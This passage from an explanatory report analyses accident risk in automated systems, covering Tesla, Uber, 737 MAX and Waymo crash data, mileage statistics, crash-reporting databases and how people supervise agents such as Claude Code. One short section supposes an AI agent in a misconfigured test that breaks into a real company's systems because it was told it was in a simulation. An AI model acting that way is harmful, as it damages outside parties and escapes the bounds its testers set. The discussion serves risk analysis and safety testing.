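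The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the car's data. The driver had engaged the software but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The speed limit was 30 mph, and the street ended at a junction where he needed to turn right. A Tesla executive quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the accelerator was still pressed after the impact.

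If these findings hold, the accident was an error of commission rather than complacency, since nothing published so far shows that the software made a mistake that the driver missed. Why the driver pressed the pedal is still unknown. He may have mistaken it for the brake, which also happens in ordinary cars, but investigators have not said so. If he was trying to stop the car because he thought it was malfunctioning, the automation would have contributed indirectly.

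The case also shows a risk of letting a person override the machine. Designers normally give the driver the final say because the software may be wrong, but a mistaken driver can then cancel a correct action by the software. An analyst needs to include both possibilities.

Early accounts of such crashes can be wrong. After a Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) warned against drawing conclusions about the cause from its preliminary report. In its final report in 2023, the agency found that the driver had been in the driver's seat, and attributed the crash to speeding and alcohol impairment.

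### AI agents in a misconfigured test

Human and machine errors could also combine when people test AI agents. If testers tell a model that it is in a simulation and ask it to break into computer systems, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet, the model could break into a real company's systems.

Such a test depends on isolation for safety, since nothing a model does inside a sealed environment can harm anyone outside it. As a second safeguard, the model might detect that the systems are real and stop.

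The testers' mistaken belief that the environment was sealed would weaken both safeguards, because they would leave the connection open and give the model a reason to dismiss signs that the systems were real. Multiplying the chance of a configuration error by the chance that a model attacks a system it knows to be real would therefore underestimate the risk. The second probability should come from models told they are in a simulation.

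### Blaming the operator or the design

Investigators, courts and professionals often disagree about whether the operator or the designer was more at fault. After the Tempe crash, a prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB had also put her failure first, but had traced much of the problem to Uber's management.

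Opinion was more sharply divided over the 737 MAX accidents. KNKT criticised the aircraft's design, but also found that Lion Air's pilots had coordinated poorly and that mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that was misaligned by about 21 degrees. Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about flight safety, worried that the focus on Boeing would obscure the need for better pilot training. The NTSB's 2019 report did not settle the matter. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* quotes the agency's chairman, who stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

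Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had started the sequence of events, but objected that the report included too little about the crew's failure to use the electric trim enough or manage engine thrust properly.

The best evidence for Albright's view is that the first Lion Air crew landed safely with the same fault, so the right actions could save the aircraft. But that crew had help from a third pilot and still took far longer than three seconds to switch off the motor. The Ethiopian pilots had a directive describing the fault, used the switches as instructed, and crashed anyway. Better training might have helped both accident crews, but a second sensor would have protected every crew, regardless of training. Indonesia's investigators similarly wrote that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design with redundancy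 (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, 2019).

Investigators told victims' families that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had been consistent with industry guidelines but had turned out to be wrong (The Jakarta Post, 2019). Blaming Boeing alone would leave those guidelines in place for other manufacturers, so the NTSB addressed its recommendations to the FAA.

When an accident requires two failures, preventing either one prevents the accident. A risk analyst can therefore compare remedies by how many accidents each would prevent and what each would cost, without deciding who was at fault. Courts and the public also care about fairness, but a verdict against a driver does not show that warning other drivers will prevent accidents.

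### What investigations cannot show

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told an event's outcome thought it had been more predictable than people who had not. The NTSB has good support for saying that the San Antonio driver had adequate opportunity to respond, because another driver had just swerved round the same stopped car. The same judgement is harder to check in the Philadelphia crash, where the driver ahead also swerved, but lost control and hit the barriers. Her manoeuvre may have hidden the stopped cars from the Ford until shortly before the crash.

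Investigators also mainly study accidents, so they rarely see risky behaviour that ends safely. Suppose that 8 of 10 drivers who crashed while using automation had been looking away from the road. If drivers using automation look away 20 per cent of the time, a crash is 16 times as likely when they look away. If they look away 80 per cent of the time, looking away makes no difference. The crash reports would be identical in both cases, so investigators would need a record of ordinary driving to tell them apart.

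Successful rescues are easy to miss. After the first Lion Air crew landed, the captain reported the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning or that he had switched off the stabiliser's motor. A manager treated the report as routine, and the aircraft took off again the next morning and crashed. KNKT thought the earlier flight should have been classified as a serious incident, which would have required an investigation. Investigators reconstructed it in detail only because of the crash.

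KNKT reproduces a Boeing list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stall warning shook the controls. Crews turned back on 21 of them, diverted on 3 and continued to their destination on 5. The list does not give the outcome of the remaining flight. Only one of the 30, the first Lion Air crew's flight, involved a MAX. The others suggest that pilots can usually cope with a stall warning on aircraft without MCAS, although the list may be incomplete and does not show how difficult each flight was.

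Counts of how often remote assistants intervene correctly are just as scarce. In Austin, investigators know of one question that an assistant answered wrongly on that January morning. Waymo has not published how many questions its assistants answer or how many they get wrong, so this mistake could reflect an error rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

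## What operating records show

An analyst can also estimate risk without analyzing causes, by dividing the number of accidents by the miles driven, hours flown or tasks completed. This rate already reflects the effects of software faults, inattentive people and any dependence between them, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate how often they coincide. But it requires a complete list of accidents and a reliable measure of use, and both are often missing.

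### How many miles are enough

Fatal crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a long way before its record means much. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. By the 3/n rule for failure-free testing, a fleet can show at 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher if it drives this far without a death:

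3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years.

That distance is a minimum, and a fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance.

After a death, the fleet must drive further to support the same claim. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The Poisson distribution, which suits counts of rare events, gives these distances:

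| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires data on (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

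Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so the fleet almost certainly passed 275 million in July. Two people died in crashes involving its cars during those miles, counting crashes regardless of fault, as Waymo does in its own statistics. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit and killed him. With two deaths, the fleet would need 578 million miles, rather than 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013.

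The benchmark also fits Waymo poorly because it covers all American roads and includes motorcycles and lorries, whereas Waymo has driven mainly on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

A fleet driving 4 million miles a week needs about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and its developer will update the software many times in that period. Treating all the miles as one test assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer, called the RAND paper dated and said that researchers had since explored many limits to using such a calculation as proof of acceptable safety.

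By Tesla's count, its customers had driven far more miles, over 8 billion, with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by February 2026. A driver supervises the software on these trips, so the total cannot show how either would perform without the other.

### Waymo's crash rates

Injuries are common enough to compare over shorter distances. The table shows approximate counts, calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes for its driverless miles through June 2026.

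| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% |

Waymo derives the human figures from police reports and traffic volumes in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction shrinks from 82 to 74 per cent.

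A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers and others, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), used similar methods on 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found significantly lower rates than the human benchmarks for all three types of crash. The largest reduction was at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower.

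The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports from a federal database and mileage from Waymo. Companies had to report almost any contact, even a scrape that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

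They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample would have put Waymo's rate 83 per cent above the human rate of police-reported crashes. Counting only the 25 that Teoh and colleagues were sure belonged in the comparison would have put it 88 per cent below. They included another 39 "maybe" cases to avoid favouring Waymo. Their choice is reasonable, and the injury results support it, but someone who compares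 raw totals from the database could reach the opposite conclusion.

Results also differed between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two Waymo crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police may explain the smaller difference in San Francisco.

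The choice of human benchmark probably matters there too. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes its adjustment for unreported crashes and reflects the busy districts where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, including quieter streets, so their method may understate Waymo's advantage. They still find 76 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with Waymo's estimate of 90 per cent.

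Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which they open have fallen by about as much as injuries. That is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the improvement. But if empty cars add traffic, a lower crash rate per mile will prevent fewer injuries per passenger journey.

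Some critics think human drivers are too low a standard, since they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than newer human-driven cars.

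Different methods agree, so it is very likely that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president limits this conclusion to cars operating "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues also warn against extending it to new cities or other companies. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison.

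### Partial automation has no comparable record

In a 2024 study described by the NTSB, IIHS also looked for a safety benefit from partial automation. It compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. IIHS concluded that the systems are mainly a convenience.

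By contrast, automatic emergency braking roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, according to Waymo's summary of the research. A driver who has emergency braking may gain little from software that also steers, or the steering may prevent some crashes while inattention causes others. The total doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The study also compared cars by their equipment. If drivers used partial automation for 10 per cent of their miles, and it halved their crash rate during those miles, their overall rate would fall by only 5 per cent. A change that small, in either direction, would be hard to detect. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may perform differently.

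### Which crashes reach the database

Since July 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automation. For partial automation, a report is due if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash had one of five consequences:

- a death
- a trip to hospital
- an airbag opening
- a vehicle needing a tow
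- involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

Through December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine carmakers each filed fewer than 10. These counts are weak evidence of which system is safest. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which was the source of 83 per cent of its reports. Ford's system did not transmit whether the airbags had opened, and the company did not design it to identify crashes that the order covers.

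Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum. It learned of another in Philadelphia about a month after the crash, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Since Ford missed two crashes that killed three people in total, it has probably missed less serious ones as well.

A lack of equipped cars cannot fully explain the other carmakers' low crash totals, because partial automation is common. Among 2023 models from a group of carmakers that did not include Tesla, 54 per cent could keep themselves centred in a lane. But nobody publishes comparable figures for how far drivers travel with these systems switched on, so even a complete list of crashes would not give a crash rate.

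The 30-second rule also doesn't establish what caused a crash. It covers crashes in which the driver switched off the system just beforehand, which prevents companies from leaving out failed attempts to take over. It would also cover crashes caused by a driver's own mistake after overriding working software.

The reports on driverless cars have different flaws. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records but found only 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and their contractors filed duplicates. Companies redacted nearly all the descriptions at least in part, and some completely. Many incidents were also trivial. Waymo calculates that 41 per cent of its reported single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold, which should remove many such cases but makes totals from before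 and after hard to compare.

The database records the human role especially poorly. It lists the operator of driverless Waymo cars as "none" and that of cars run by Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors, as "remote", although both companies used remote assistants. Teoh and colleagues judged 37 per cent of the Cruise incidents with a remote operator serious enough to report to the police, compared with 17 per cent of the driverless Waymo incidents. These figures compare two companies, but an analyst who trusted the labels might conclude that remote assistance makes crashes worse. The database also does not distinguish between a person who drives the car remotely and one who only responds to queries from it.

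### What the car has to record

Crash reports are limited by the data that survive the crash. According to the NTSB, no US federal rule requires a car to record whether partial automation was on or what it was doing. If a manufacturer fits an event data recorder, the "black box" found in most cars, a federal standard specifies what it must store. The standard covers data such as speed before impact but leaves out automation and crash-avoidance features. The recordings from Ford's cars were voluntary, and some were incomplete or inconsistent.

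United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries apply but the United States does not, require more. Regulation 157 covers certain Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It requires a log of when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. Regulation 171 covers partial automation and requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety-critical events to the authorities. Records like these can establish who was in control, but they can't by themselves show whether a driver understood what the car was about to do.

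### Sixty accident reports

Detailed accident reports can fill in some of what databases omit. Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan (2025), in *Risk Perception in Complex Systems*, compared 30 reports on American process plants with 30 on vehicles with various levels of automation. They used a language model to extract the details and checked its output by hand. The plants used conventional automation with no AI.

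| Main type of failure | Plants | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural or operating mistake | 27% | 20% |
| Over-reliance on automation | 20% | 30% |
| Passive monitoring | 17% | 37% |
| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 13% | 10% |
| Missed or late maintenance | 23% | 3% |

Over-reliance and passive monitoring together account for two thirds of the vehicle cases and just over a third of the plant cases. This fits the jobs people were doing. Just over half of the people in the vehicle cases were supervising, compared with fewer than a quarter in the plants, where more were operating or repairing equipment. But the categories overlap, since a driver who trusts the car too much may also stop watching it. One researcher did all the coding, with checks by the other two. The critics of "complacency" would also ask how investigators established that these people should have been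 watching more closely.

Wen and colleagues also found that human intervention was ineffective in 83 per cent of the plant cases and 67 per cent of the vehicle cases. Investigators rarely study the failures that people caught, so an operator who catches 99 of every 100 dangerous failures may appear in the reports only for the one she missed. An analyst therefore should not put these figures into an event tree.

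### How people supervise in practice

Records of ordinary supervision avoid this problem because they include the occasions when nothing went wrong, but few companies publish them. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023, shortly after it stopped driverless operation, that its cars received remote help about once every four to five miles.

Waymo's cars may ask for help at a very different rate, but if they ask often, even a small share of wrong answers would matter. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and asks for help every 4.5 miles would send about 890,000 requests. If assistants answered 1 in 10,000 wrongly, they would make about 90 mistakes a week. Most would probably be harmless, and few would appear in a crash database. The wrong answer in Austin, for example, led a Waymo past a stopped school bus without causing a crash. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance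 in line with industry best practice, but it has not published an error rate.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

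The first change looks like complacency, but the second suggests that experienced users were supervising differently. They may have stopped checking every step and instead intervened when the work went in the wrong direction. This could use attention efficiently, but it offers less protection against a single harmful command, such as one that deletes a database. Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways, such as the kind of work they do.

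Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. This figure alone does not measure how careful they were. If 7 per cent of the requests were dangerous, users could have refused all of the dangerous ones or none of them. A company could find out by inserting harmless test requests that a careful user should refuse, then counting how many users approve them. Repeating the test after the agent had gone weeks without a mistake would show how much a good record weakens supervision.

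### What a total leaves out

An accident rate for supervised automation is the rate of dangerous machine failures multiplied by the share of them that the person fails to catch. Very different systems can produce the same total, as two invented cars show:

| | Dangerous failures per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Car B | 1.25 | 80% | 1 |

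Car A's low crash rate depends heavily on its driver. If she becomes twice as likely to miss a failure, crashes double. Car B's driver already misses most failures, so even if she stopped watching altogether, crashes would rise by only a quarter. If the makers removed the drivers on the basis of their records, Car A would crash 10 times per million miles and Car B 1.25 times. Crash totals would not show this difference beforehand.

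Other people also affect a driverless car's crash rate. Remote assistants prevent some crashes, and nearby drivers avoid others by braking or swerving. This help lowers the rate but doesn't appear in the crash record. Crashes that other drivers cause raise the rate. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence of how its whole service performs in current traffic, but weaker evidence of how the software would perform with fewer assistants.

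To separate the system's contribution to safety from the person's, companies need to record each time a person intervenes and work out what would have happened otherwise. Kalra and Paddock describe developers doing this with test drivers. After a driver takes over, engineers assess whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not intervened. Some takeovers will have been unnecessary, and the accuracy of the assessment depends on how well the engineers can predict the movements of the car and everyone around it.

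The same method could work for the stopped vehicle. A carmaker could count how often its customers brake before the software does, and use simulations to estimate how many of those cars would have stopped anyway. It would also need to count times the car braked and the driver did not, because in some of them the car prevented a crash when the driver was not ready to act. No US federal rule requires carmakers to record or report either kind of event for partial automation when no crash follows.
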